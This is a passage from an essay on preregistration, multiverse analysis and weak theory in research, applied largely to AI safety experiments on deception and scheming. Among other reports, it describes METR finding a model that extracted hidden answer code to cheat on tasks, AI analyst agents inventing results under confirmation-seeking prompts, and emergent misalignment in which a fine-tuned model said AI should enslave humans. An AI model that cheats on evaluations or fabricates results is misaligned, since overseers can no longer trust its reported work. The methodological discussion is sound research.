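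He also worried that researchers might not bother to write up failures for a journal their colleagues didn't respect, and that the registry would have little value unless many of them joined. The registry might also lead everyone to follow the same few projects, although it could equally stop them all from trying the same bad idea first.

Secrecy is another problem, because some safety research will stay inside companies and some is hazardous to publish, for instance because it explains how to get around a safeguard. Including hazardous work in the registry would draw attention to it, but if it were left out, a novice might notice the gap and fill it. Scher admitted that this last argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear map of the field. His stronger points were that registering a study shouldn't oblige researchers to publish a dangerous result, and that a registered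 study's failure to appear may itself reveal something.

Scher concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as offering small grants for writing up negative results and having respected researchers encourage their publication. Those would probably produce more negative results per dollar. But readers still wouldn't know how many failures lay behind a particular success, because grant recipients would choose what to write up.

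### The Alignment Journal

AI safety is getting its own journal, though not the one Scher had in mind. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one possible scale, they would receive $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and an extra $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline. The organisers think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Even if a registered report doubled the cost of reviewing, that cost would still be small compared with the cost of producing a typical paper. It would be harder to justify for an experiment that took one person a week.

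Payment partly answers Scher's objection about reviewers' time. One reader of the journal's early announcements asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental setup. A member of the team, giving a personal view, thought this was a low priority because the journal would focus on foundational and conceptual work, which is less prone to publication bias than experimental psychology. Another reader suggested registered reports for expensive computational experiments, and mentioned complaints that AI companies report their successes while safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures. Someone objected that only compulsory registration would stop this selective reporting, and that authors would take their unregistered work to a journal that didn't require it.

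That is a fair objection to a mandate by a single journal, but a journal can offer registered reports as an option without other journals agreeing to it. Authors who chose the option would get a promise of publication, and readers would get at least some papers that nobody had selected for their results.

By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had appointed its editors and begun inviting submissions, and it planned to open to everyone in October. Its policy doesn't provide for registered reports. The journal says it would like more negative results, by which it means things like impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published findings. It also wants claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. It rejects without review most training techniques supported mainly by their performance, and most tests of how models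 tend to behave, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. The journal would therefore probably reject the deception experiment without review, whatever it found, though the researchers might still ask Gundersen's question.

### Sealed plans

The objection that teams need to keep their plans secret has the best technical answer, because a team can register a plan and have the date recorded without showing the plan to anyone. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, the Open Science Framework, a public registry, can keep a registration private for up to four years, and another service, AsPredicted, can keep one private indefinitely.

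A company that doesn't want to leave its plans on somebody else's server can publish a hash of them instead. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file that matches it.

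On 12 October 2026 the company posts the hash of its plan somewhere it can't later edit, and keeps the plan private. In 2028 it releases the plan along with the results. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one from 2026. The company should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider might discover a short plan by hashing guesses at its wording until one matched.

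A match proves that this exact file existed by 12 October 2026. It doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the experiment, that it followed the plan afterwards, or that there was only one plan, and it doesn't make a vague plan precise. The company could post hashes of 20 plans for 20 different tests, run them all, and open only the plan for the test that succeeded. That plan would match its hash, but if the other 19 had tested the same method, the reader would be back to a 28% chance that the method works. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention multiple registrations as a kind of fraud that preregistration can't prevent. A suspicious reader can at least look for the other plans when they are public, but hashes hide them. Sealing a plan therefore protects against HARKing but makes selective publication easier.

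A company could reduce this problem by numbering its hashes in a public list and giving each a date by which it will publish the plan. Readers could then count the plans it withheld. This also helps with Scher's worry about registered studies that never appear, since a hash doesn't reveal even the subject of the study unless the plan is published. But readers couldn't tell whether the company had withheld a plan because the result was dangerous or embarrassing. Somebody outside the company would have to read the withheld plans and say whether any tested the same claim.

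A journal that offered registered reports could publish a hash of each accepted plan and the date of acceptance straight away, then release the plan with the finished paper. This would work because its reviewers would already have read the plan in confidence. The Alignment Journal would have to change another rule first, since it requires every submission to be publicly available as a preprint.

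## The case for running every reasonable analysis instead

Even when reviewers approve a team's plan and the team follows it exactly, the result may depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose the deception team registers that it will count refusals as honest answers. It can no longer switch rules after seeing the results, but readers don't learn whether another rule would have given a different answer. A computer can now run hundreds of analyses in minutes, so some methodologists think researchers should report all the reasonable ones instead of committing to one.

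Steegen, Gelman and colleagues (2016) named this approach in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that researchers partly construct their data when they decide whom to exclude, where to divide one group from another and which answers to combine. Each combination of defensible decisions produces a slightly different data set, and in a multiverse analysis the researcher runs the same test on all of them. They think preregistration is no substitute, because a choice made in advance can be just as arbitrary as one made later.

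### One survey and 120 data sets

Their example is a survey of 275 women in which fertility seemed to affect religious feeling. Single women were less religious at peak fertility than at other times, while women in relationships were more religious (p = .012). The original researchers compared days 7 to 14 of the cycle with days 17 to 25 and counted women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single.

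Steegen and colleagues found four other ways of dividing the cycle in papers by the lead researcher and her collaborators. They also varied how they estimated the day of the cycle, how they defined a relationship, and how they excluded women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. That gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only seven of the remaining 120 (6%) produced a significant result, about what one would expect if fertility had no effect.

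A second survey, of 502 women, had repeated the finding with an even smaller p-value (.004). For this survey, 88 of the 210 combinations were significant, which is harder to interpret. The result for social attitudes was nearly always significant if women who were dating or involved with one partner counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. Further analysis can't settle which group they belonged in, but a clearer survey question would have. It would also have reduced the 120 combinations in the first survey to 40. Showing which measurement needs fixing may be the most useful thing a multiverse analysis does, and a single registered analysis would have missed this problem.

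### Testing the whole set at once

It isn't obvious what to conclude when 42% of the analyses are significant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, proposed a way to find out whether a set of results is better than chance in *Specification Curve* (2015). They call each complete combination of choices a specification. The researcher first lists every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another. The researcher then runs them all and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. This plot is the specification curve. The last step is a joint test of the whole curve.

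Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters proposing different analyses under which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues listed 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimate pointed in the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37.

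To see whether 37 was more than chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the storms. In the shuffled data, a storm's name can't affect its death toll, but the data still have their other peculiarities, such as a few extremely deadly storms. They made 500 shuffled data sets and ran all 1,728 specifications on each. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant. The joint p-value is therefore 425/500, or .85, so the real names produced no more significant results than random names usually do.

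By contrast, a sound finding holds up across most reasonable analyses. In one experiment, economists answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed the data using 90 specifications, and 85 gave significant results. Hardly any shuffled data sets produced as many significant results (p < .002).

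The joint test can also be sounder than the analyses it combines. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) simulated data with no real effect and analysed them with a type of regression unsuited to the data. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so only about 5% of the time, because it compared the results with what the same faulty regressions would produce by chance.

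### 432 specifications for the deception experiment

A modest list of options for the deception experiment gives 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 432 specifications.

| Choice | Options | New conversations needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Six wordings of the temptation to lie | Yes |
| Model | Four models, each with a trained and an untrained copy | Yes, and new training |
| Temperature | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Yes |
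| Scoring | Count only false statements, or misleading omissions as well | No |
| Exclusions | Keep everything and count refusals as honest; drop refusals; drop refusals and conversations in which the model remarks that this is a test | No |

Only the last two choices concern the analysis, and they give six ways to analyse the same conversations. The first three change the experiment itself, as do most of the choices behind Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications. Those three give 72 experiments of 480 conversations each, or 34,560 conversations, which would cost about $700 at two cents apiece. Training four models could cost far more, but running all six analyses may add almost nothing to the cost of the study.

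The two kinds of choice also need different interpretations. If the benefit disappears when the grader counts omissions, the training may only have replaced lies with omissions. If it disappears on one model out of four, the method may still work on the other three. Reporting only the percentage of analyses with significant results would hide this difference.

For the joint test, the team would keep the graded conversations in each of the 72 experiments as they are and shuffle the labels that show which 240 came from the trained copy. It would then recalculate all 432 differences and repeat the process 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled sets showed a median fall in deception as large as the real one, the team would have good evidence that these trained copies behave differently, though the evidence would still have the weakness of relying on one training run.

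The scoring rule probably deserves the most scrutiny. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), independent teams reanalysed 110 recent articles from leading journals. Overall, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction, but only 45% did when the teams changed how they measured the outcome. The articles weren't a random sample, and the 45% comes from 96 reanalyses. Still, the scoring rule may matter at least as much in AI safety research, because "deception" is surely harder to measure than most things economists study.

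### Asking many analysts

Another way to find out what reasonable analyses would show is to give many teams the same data and let each choose its own analysis. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

If every team had registered its plan first, the split might have been much the same, since honest teams can prefer different analyses. A reader who saw only one of the 29 registered papers, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of seeing one of the nine that missed significance. That is a good reason to want more than one analysis, but it doesn't show that the evidence was evenly balanced, because a result that misses significance isn't evidence that referees are fair.

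Projects like this take months or years to organise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents analysed the referee data, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and American election surveys. They used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their professed ideology. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report without human help.

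The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five personas. The standard persona was neutral, the sceptical one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and the positive one believed it was true. The confirmation-seeking persona was told to search for the most favourable analysis it could defend, and the last was told to maximise the evidence at all costs. An AI auditor then read the full record of every run and rejected those with faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

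Agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions, and on the election surveys they even disagreed about the direction of the effect. Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the coding trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the confirmation-seeking persona's runs and 21% of the sceptical persona's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

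Two of the personas had instructions to hunt for a positive result, so these gaps don't measure honest disagreement. An agent's opinion mattered much less than those instructions, and the sceptical and positive personas reached fairly similar conclusions. The auditor is also a weak point, because it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analysts and the one whose runs passed most often. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor from another model family would have been more convincing.

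Bertran and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should report a multiverse with it and disclose the exact prompts. The prompts seem at least as important as the number of analyses, because a company could tell 500 agents to find that its safety training works and then publish 500 analyses that all support that conclusion.

One of their further tests favours preregistration. They gave agents the specification that one human team wrote in the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. A detailed plan can evidently remove most of the disagreement, although another team's equally detailed plan might have led to a different answer.

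### How METR scored cheating

AI safety already has an example of a result that depends on one choice. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

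| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The third figure would put it far ahead of Opus. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

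METR was clearly right to publish all three figures rather than only the 11.3 hours its standard rule produced. Because the rule already existed, nobody could have accused METR of choosing that figure to suit a conclusion. But published alone, it would have looked like an ordinary result with an ordinary margin of error.

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake, though. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. Counting it as success credits the model with weeks of work when it may only have found the answer, although an ability to find hidden answers is also worrying. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

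The three figures showed that the measurement was unreliable, but couldn't establish how capable the model was. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can draw up the list of analyses, and that different experts will produce different lists. They think eliminating subjectivity is neither possible nor desirable.

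In the deception experiment, the result could depend entirely on how the team counts refusals. Suppose the untrained copy lies in 30% of conversations, and the training only makes the model refuse half of all requests at random. Deception falls from 30% to 15% if refusals count as honest, but stays at 30% if the team excludes them. Reporting both analyses would show readers that the result depends on this choice, but the team still has to say whether a model that refuses half of its requests has become more honest.

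A team could also choose its list of analyses to get the answer it wants. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses, and suggests having many people help choose them. That would make it harder for one team to bias the list, though the people it asks may share the same assumptions.

Adding poor analyses can hide an effect that a good one would find. Suppose the training works, but only one of the six prompts tempts the models to lie. Under the other five, both copies almost never deceive anyone, so there is no difference to find. With 80% power, about 58 of the 72 specifications that use the good prompt will be significant, which is only 13% of all 432, and the median difference will be close to zero. A developer could exploit this to cast doubt on a finding that its model deceives people, by repeating the experiment with many prompts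 that rarely tempt the model to lie. Bryan and colleagues (2019) warn in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that researchers who repeat a study can make a real effect disappear through their choice of analysis.

The joint test may catch this, depending on which version researchers use. Shuffled data would produce only about four significant results with the good prompt, so a test that counts significant results would easily detect the 58, but a test based on the median would miss them. Simonsohn and colleagues offer both versions, and the two can disagree on real data. In the CV experiment, the original researchers had also reported that Black applicants gained less from having a better CV. The joint p-value for that claim was .030 by the median and .162 by the number of significant results. Choosing between the versions is therefore itself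 a researcher degree of freedom. The developers of specr, a software package for specification curves, explain in *Inference with specification curve analysis* that they hesitated to add the joint test because it was unclear when researchers should use it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Reporting how many analyses were significant is not a substitute for the joint test. Jessica Hullman, in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to reproduce one of her own papers and add a multiverse. It did the work far faster than she could have, then summarised the results by how often they were significant. She objects that specifications are not random draws from anything, so that frequency has no clear meaning.

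The count of significant specifications can be misleading in the deception experiment. Suppose 36 of the 432 specifications are significant, when about 22 would be expected if the training does nothing. If the specifications were independent, chance would produce 36 or more only about 0.2% of the time, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But every set of conversations appears in six specifications. If those six always agree, the 36 significant specifications amount to only six significant results out of 72, and chance would produce at least that many about 15% of the time. The shuffling test avoids this error because the shuffled data contain the same overlaps.

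A multiverse also can't include experiments that nobody reported. If five teams each tested a useless method using all 432 specifications and a joint test, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one publishable success. A single team that tries twelve prompts and reports six can choose from 924 possible sets.

Simonsohn and colleagues argue that a biased choice of hundreds of analyses is harder to hide than a biased choice of one. That is probably true when critics have the data, because they can run any analysis a research team left out, but they can't analyse conversations the team never released.

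### Registering the multiverse

Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the specification curve. An ordinary analysis plan commits researchers to one analysis before they know whether other valid ones would support the same conclusion. Steegen and colleagues describe the average p-value across a multiverse as the p-value of a hypothetical registered study that picked its analysis at random. Registering the whole set removes the luck of that choice, and a public list makes it harder to drop unfavourable results later.

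The deception team could register all 432 specifications, the shuffling procedure, and the median as the only statistic for the joint test. It would also need a rule for turning the results into a verdict, since otherwise it could pick whichever of the 432 results favoured its claim. For example, the claim might pass only if the joint test gives p < .05 and, under both scoring rules, the trained copy deceives less on at least three of the four models. The team could also require the median to fall even among the specifications that drop refusals. A sceptical outsider could propose some of the prompts, and a small pilot could check beforehand that each one elicits lies from the untrained models.

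The list will still be incomplete because, as Simonsohn and colleagues admit, nobody can think of every valid analysis in one sitting. If the team later thinks of a 433rd analysis, it can run it and label it exploratory. A fault shared by all the registered analyses is a more serious problem. For example, if the grader can't detect a subtle lie, it will miss that lie in all 432.

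## The case that preregistration cannot repair weak theory or exploratory science

Several psychologists and statisticians think that faulty theories, concepts and measures, such as a grader that misses subtle lies, do more damage than p-hacking. They regard preregistration as a side issue, and some worry that it makes weak research look strong.

### A lucky guess with a date on it

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory. In an early draft, titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best", they imagined a researcher who guesses the outcome of an experiment at random and happens to be right. Nobody would trust that "theory" to predict the next experiment, and they asked why preregistering it should make anyone trust it more.

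Suppose a team registers the claim that training a model on poetry makes it less deceptive, with no particular reason to expect this, and that such guesses are right 1% of the time. By Ioannidis's formula, a significant result from a single planned test with 80% power raises the probability that the claim is true to only 14%, compared with 80% for a method with a 20% prior. If the team had secretly run 20 independent variants and reported the best, the probability would be under 2%. Registration therefore helps, but a registered success is still unconvincing when there was no good reason to expect the effect.

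The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered the draft sentence by sentence in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He listed ten points of agreement, including that preregistration doesn't compensate for weak theory, and called preregistration "a crutch for a crutch". He disagreed mainly about whether good theory could replace it. He pointed out that astrophysicists have much stronger theories than psychologists but still often analyse data blind, so that their hopes can't influence their choices. He challenged the critics to name one psychological theory that leaves no room for alternative analyses. AI safety researchers would struggle with the same challenge, since no theory of deception specifies how to count a refusal.

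Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, replied with a different example. Suppose someone finds a strong correlation between two columns of an unlabelled data set. Another random sample from the same population would probably show it too, but nobody knows what the population is. Safety claims have a serious problem of this kind. If a trained model lies less in 480 invented scenarios, it will probably lie less in another 480 written the same way. But without a theory of why the training works, nobody could know whether to expect the same with real users, and registering the first experiment doesn't supply that theory.

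### Using the same data twice

Nosek and colleagues want researchers to keep the data that suggested a hypothesis apart from the data that test it. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) object that no law of statistics requires this. Even an ordinary t-test takes the sample size, the mean and the standard deviation from the same data. The test is valid because statisticians worked out the distribution of the resulting ratio. They argue that researchers need to use the right probability distribution given everything they have already done with the data.

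Suppose the deception team has no idea whether its method raises or lowers deception. It looks at the results, sees a fall, and only then decides to test for a fall. Let Z be the size of the fall in standard errors. A planned one-sided test passes when Z is above 1.645, which happens 5% of the time if the method does nothing. But this team would test for a fall only after seeing one, so its false-positive rate is

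$$P(Z > 1.645 \mid Z > 0) = \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.10$$

The team can bring the false-positive rate back to 5% by raising the threshold to 1.96. The test is then valid, even though the team took its hypothesis from the data and registered nothing. Devezer and colleagues simulated a million experiments using a similar procedure, which took almost every part of the test from the data, and the p-values were still valid.

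They conclude that the labels "confirmatory" and "exploratory" don't separate valid inferences from invalid ones. An unplanned analysis can strictly control its error rate, and a planned one can fail because its assumptions are false. If the 240 scenarios for each copy are 24 stories, each told in ten slightly different ways, a registered test that treats them as independent may greatly overstate the certainty of its result. Registration would then add what Devezer and colleagues call a "superficial veneer of rigor". Rubin adds that neither statisticians nor philosophers of science have an agreed formal definition of the distinction.

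A post on Wagenmakers's blog, *The Torture of Straw Men*, responded to the criticism. On this point, at least, the criticism addressed a claim that Wagenmakers and his colleagues had actually made. They had written that, for testing hypotheses, "the data may be used only once", which is false as a general statement.

The alternative requires information readers usually don't have. Suppose the team looks at 12 topics of conversation, tests only the one with the largest fall, and gets p = .01. If it discloses this, readers can easily correct the result. The probability that at least one of 12 independent topics would reach a p-value that low by chance is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Readers can't make this correction if the team doesn't mention the other 11 topics. In the situation that worried Gelman and Loken, even the team can't make it, because it doesn't know which test it would have run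 if the data had looked different.

An inference can be valid without a dated plan, but a reader may need the plan to tell that it is valid. Devezer and colleagues make a large concession when they accept that registration has social benefits, such as a record of studies that is relatively free from publication bias.

### Openness without a date

Mark Rubin doubts that readers need a dated plan. In *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020), he examines 17 reasons for thinking that they do. He says a dated plan provides "historical transparency" because it shows what the researchers originally intended. Rubin thinks "contemporary transparency" can serve the same purpose if researchers explain the reasons for their present hypotheses and analyses, publish their data and materials, and show that their conclusions survive other reasonable approaches. He also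 thinks historical transparency focuses too much on what particular researchers predicted at a particular moment. Open data let other people ask questions that the original team never thought of.

Lakens (2024) sees this as a disagreement about the philosophy of science. One view is that scientists who don't mention any flexible analysis can be trusted to have done none. The other is that scientists should be able to check their colleagues' claims without taking anyone's word for it, which requires a way to see how severe a test was. Lakens accepts that nobody is obliged to share the second view. Nosek, Beck and colleagues, in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, say that registration reduces *unnoticed* flexibility. This is a problem for Rubin, because researchers can't be open about choices they don't realise they made.

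Rubin's proposal works best when everything is public. If a team releases its trained model, code and all its conversations, a sceptic can write new scenarios and test the model on them, which gives better evidence than a perfect plan with no access to the model. But companies do much of the research on the most advanced models, and they seldom release those models. Outsiders may then have little to judge except the explanation, and a plausible explanation is easy to produce. The team in the first section had one ready in case its method worked best in conversations about money and another in case it worked best in conversations about medicine, and a language model could have written either in seconds.

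### Concepts before tests

Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, including Lakens, make a friendlier criticism in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2020). They consider psychology's reforms necessary, but found that even highly motivated researchers couldn't say in statistical terms what their theories predicted. When asked how large an effect to expect, researchers often fell back on a conventional "medium" effect or their software's default setting.

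Scheel and colleagues blame a weak "derivation chain", the psychologist Paul Meehl's term for the definitions and assumptions that lead from a theory to a predicted observation. Researchers have to define their concepts, develop ways to measure them, and work out how they affect one another. They also need to know where the theory applies and what else must be true for the experiment to work. If any of this is missing, researchers may learn nothing about the theory from a failed prediction.

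Scheel and colleagues' main example is research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The researchers started with historical texts, interviews, diaries and observation of cultural practices. They developed a questionnaire, tested it in 19 countries, and dropped questions that didn't translate. At first they thought the feeling arose when a close relationship suddenly intensified. Then they found that people could have it while listening alone to certain music, so they revised the theory to require only that a relationship become more salient. Scheel and colleagues still thought the revised idea wasn't ready for a confirmatory test, partly because nobody had a reliable way to make a relationship more salient in the laboratory.

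Few terms in AI safety have been prepared this carefully. The table shows what three common terms usually imply and, for each, a narrower claim that a team could register instead.

| Term | What it implies | A narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model is trying to make the user believe something false | When the user asks about a document, the model contradicts what it has just read there |
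| Scheming | The model hides its real aims from its developers and behaves well while it expects them to be watching | The model breaks a stated rule more often when the prompt says that nobody keeps logs |
| Goal | The model pursues the same outcome in different situations | When researchers block one route to the outcome, the model takes another in at least half of 50 new scenarios |

The narrower claim about deception is fairly easy to test, but a model that contradicts a document may have misread it. A control in which the model has no reason to lie could help. If the model gets the facts right there, misreading becomes a less likely explanation.

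Scheming is harder to test because both negative and positive results are ambiguous. If the model behaves equally well with and without logs, it may have no hidden aims, or it may not have believed the prompt when told it was unmonitored. The researchers would need separate evidence that it did. If it behaves worse without logs, it may be scheming, or it may have learned from its training data that people are less careful about rules when nobody keeps records.

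"Goal" is probably the least ready of the three terms. Researchers disagree about how consistently a model must pursue an outcome before the word applies, and the table's threshold of "half of 50 scenarios" is as arbitrary as psychology's cutoff for a medium effect. A team can still learn something by registering the narrow claim, as long as it doesn't say it has discovered the model's goal.

Szollosi and colleagues would say that preregistering a study doesn't teach anyone to build a better theory. That seems right, but preregistering can show a team that it lacks a theory before it runs the experiment. For example, the team may find that it can't name a result that would count against the claim "this model is scheming."

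### A perfect test of the wrong thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. A measure can give perfectly consistent results without capturing that concept.

Suppose a company registers a test of its training method on models that answer questions about company records. A judge marks an answer as deceptive if it contains a statement that the records contradict. Two people apply the same rule to 100 answers and agree with the judge on 97. The company commits in advance to the model, the scenarios and the test, runs 240 conversations with each copy of the model, and reports everything.

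Unfortunately, the training has taught the model to avoid false statements but not misleading omissions. When asked whether a product had passed its safety tests, the model used to say that it had passed all three. Now the model truthfully says that the product passed the fire test, but doesn't mention that it failed the other two.

| | Untrained copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false statement | 60 (25%) | 24 (10%) |
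| Answers that mislead only by omission | 12 (5%) | 60 (25%) |
| All deceptive answers | 72 (30%) | 84 (35%) |
| What the registered measure reports | 25% | 10% |

Deception has risen from 30% to 35%, but the company announces that its method cuts deception by 60%, a statistically significant result (p = .000008). Nobody has p-hacked, switched outcomes or hidden a failure. The human check didn't catch the error because the two people applied the judge's rule, so their agreement showed only that the rule was easy to follow.

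Repeating the experiment wouldn't help either. Another team that followed the same plan would get a significant result more than 99% of the time. Devezer and colleagues argue more generally that researchers can make a result more reproducible without bringing it closer to the truth. In one of their simulations, the true effect was large, but the measurements were so noisy that almost every study found no effect.

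The company could have discovered the problem with an afternoon of exploratory work. Scheel and colleagues recommend testing background assumptions with positive and negative controls. Here a positive control would be 50 answers with planted omissions. The judge would have marked them all as honest. The company could also have asked people who had read the records to say, in their own words, what each answer would lead a customer to believe. That would have helped it define deception before writing the rule.

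A reviewer who only checked that the plan was specific, complete and followed would have had nothing to complain about.

### A discovery nobody had planned

Exploratory work can produce new hypotheses as well as improve measures. Scheel and colleagues describe how Charles Dufay investigated electricity in the early 18th century, when the known effects seemed to contradict one another. He tested which materials he could electrify and how distance changed their attraction and repulsion, and eventually proposed that there were two kinds of electricity, a hypothesis he could hardly have registered at the start.

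Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025, is a recent example of an unplanned finding in AI safety. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The team had been studying whether models can describe habits they acquire in training, and noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave itself low alignment ratings.

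Before publishing, the team showed other AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Ratings of surprise are less precise than forecasts, but collecting them early was a good precaution against hindsight bias.

A registered plan for the original project would almost certainly not have mentioned any of this, but it also would not have stopped the team from noticing it, investigating it and publishing it as exploratory. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don’t Interfere with my Art* reports that speakers at a psychology conference suggested that exploratory model building may gain little or nothing from preregistration. That is probably true when somebody first notices something odd. The critics have a better complaint, which is that journals give exploratory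 work less credit. Scheel and colleagues say that when *Cortex* created a format for exploratory work, it received few suitable papers.

The follow-up also supports Donkin and Szollosi's claim that researchers can rigorously test an explanation they thought of after seeing the data, as long as it has implications beyond the facts it was meant to explain. One explanation was that the model had picked up malicious intent from the examples, rather than just bad code. If so, training on the same code should cause little broader misbehaviour when the user in the examples has a good reason to ask for it. The team trained models on examples in which the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour did not appear. That is good evidence for the explanation whether or not anyone wrote the prediction down first, although readers have to trust the team about which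 other controls it tried.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set that it had preregistered. The effect was real on both sets, but the selected questions alone would have given a very different impression of how common it was.

Other researchers have since produced similar effects with bad medical advice, so a team could now register a test of when these effects occur. It might commit to using the next open-weight model from a developer whose models nobody has tested for them, and train 15 copies. It would train five on harmful medical advice given without explanation, five on sound advice, and five on the same harmful advice requested as examples of mistakes for a medical class. Every copy would answer the same 200 questions, which the team would fix in advance.

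In the plan, researchers could predict that all five copies in the first group will give more misaligned answers than any of the five trained on sound advice. If the kind of advice made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. They could also specify that the intent explanation fails if the classroom copies average more than two percentage points above the sound-advice copies. Treating each trained copy as one observation avoids relying on a single training run.

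The team would still have to decide what "misaligned" means. Betley and colleagues used a language model to score each answer, and counted very low scores as misaligned. That is a reasonable way to measure what a model says about enslaving people, but a claim that the model would take any step towards doing it would need a different experiment.

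## What trial registration changed in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience of compulsory registration, so it offers the best evidence on whether a mandate works. There was good reason for a mandate, because doctors can't take account of trials they have never heard of. According to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, the drug company SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and made them more prone to suicidal thoughts.

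### How registration became compulsory

In 1997 the US Congress told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, to set up a register of drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions. Sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, had 21 days after the protocol was approved to submit their information (Sheehan, 2008, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*). The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000. Two months later it held just over 4,000 studies, most of them sponsored by NIH (National Library of Medicine, 2000, *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov*).

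The law covered only some trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, complained that registration was still largely voluntary and that registers held only a small proportion of trials. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, the committee announced that its journals would no longer consider a trial for publication unless its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

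The editors also specified what a register must contain, including the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the dates of the trial. The register had to be free to read, open to every researcher and run by a non-profit organisation. ClinicalTrials.gov was then the only one they knew of that qualified. They expected sponsors to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors, and answered that public confidence outweighed these drawbacks.

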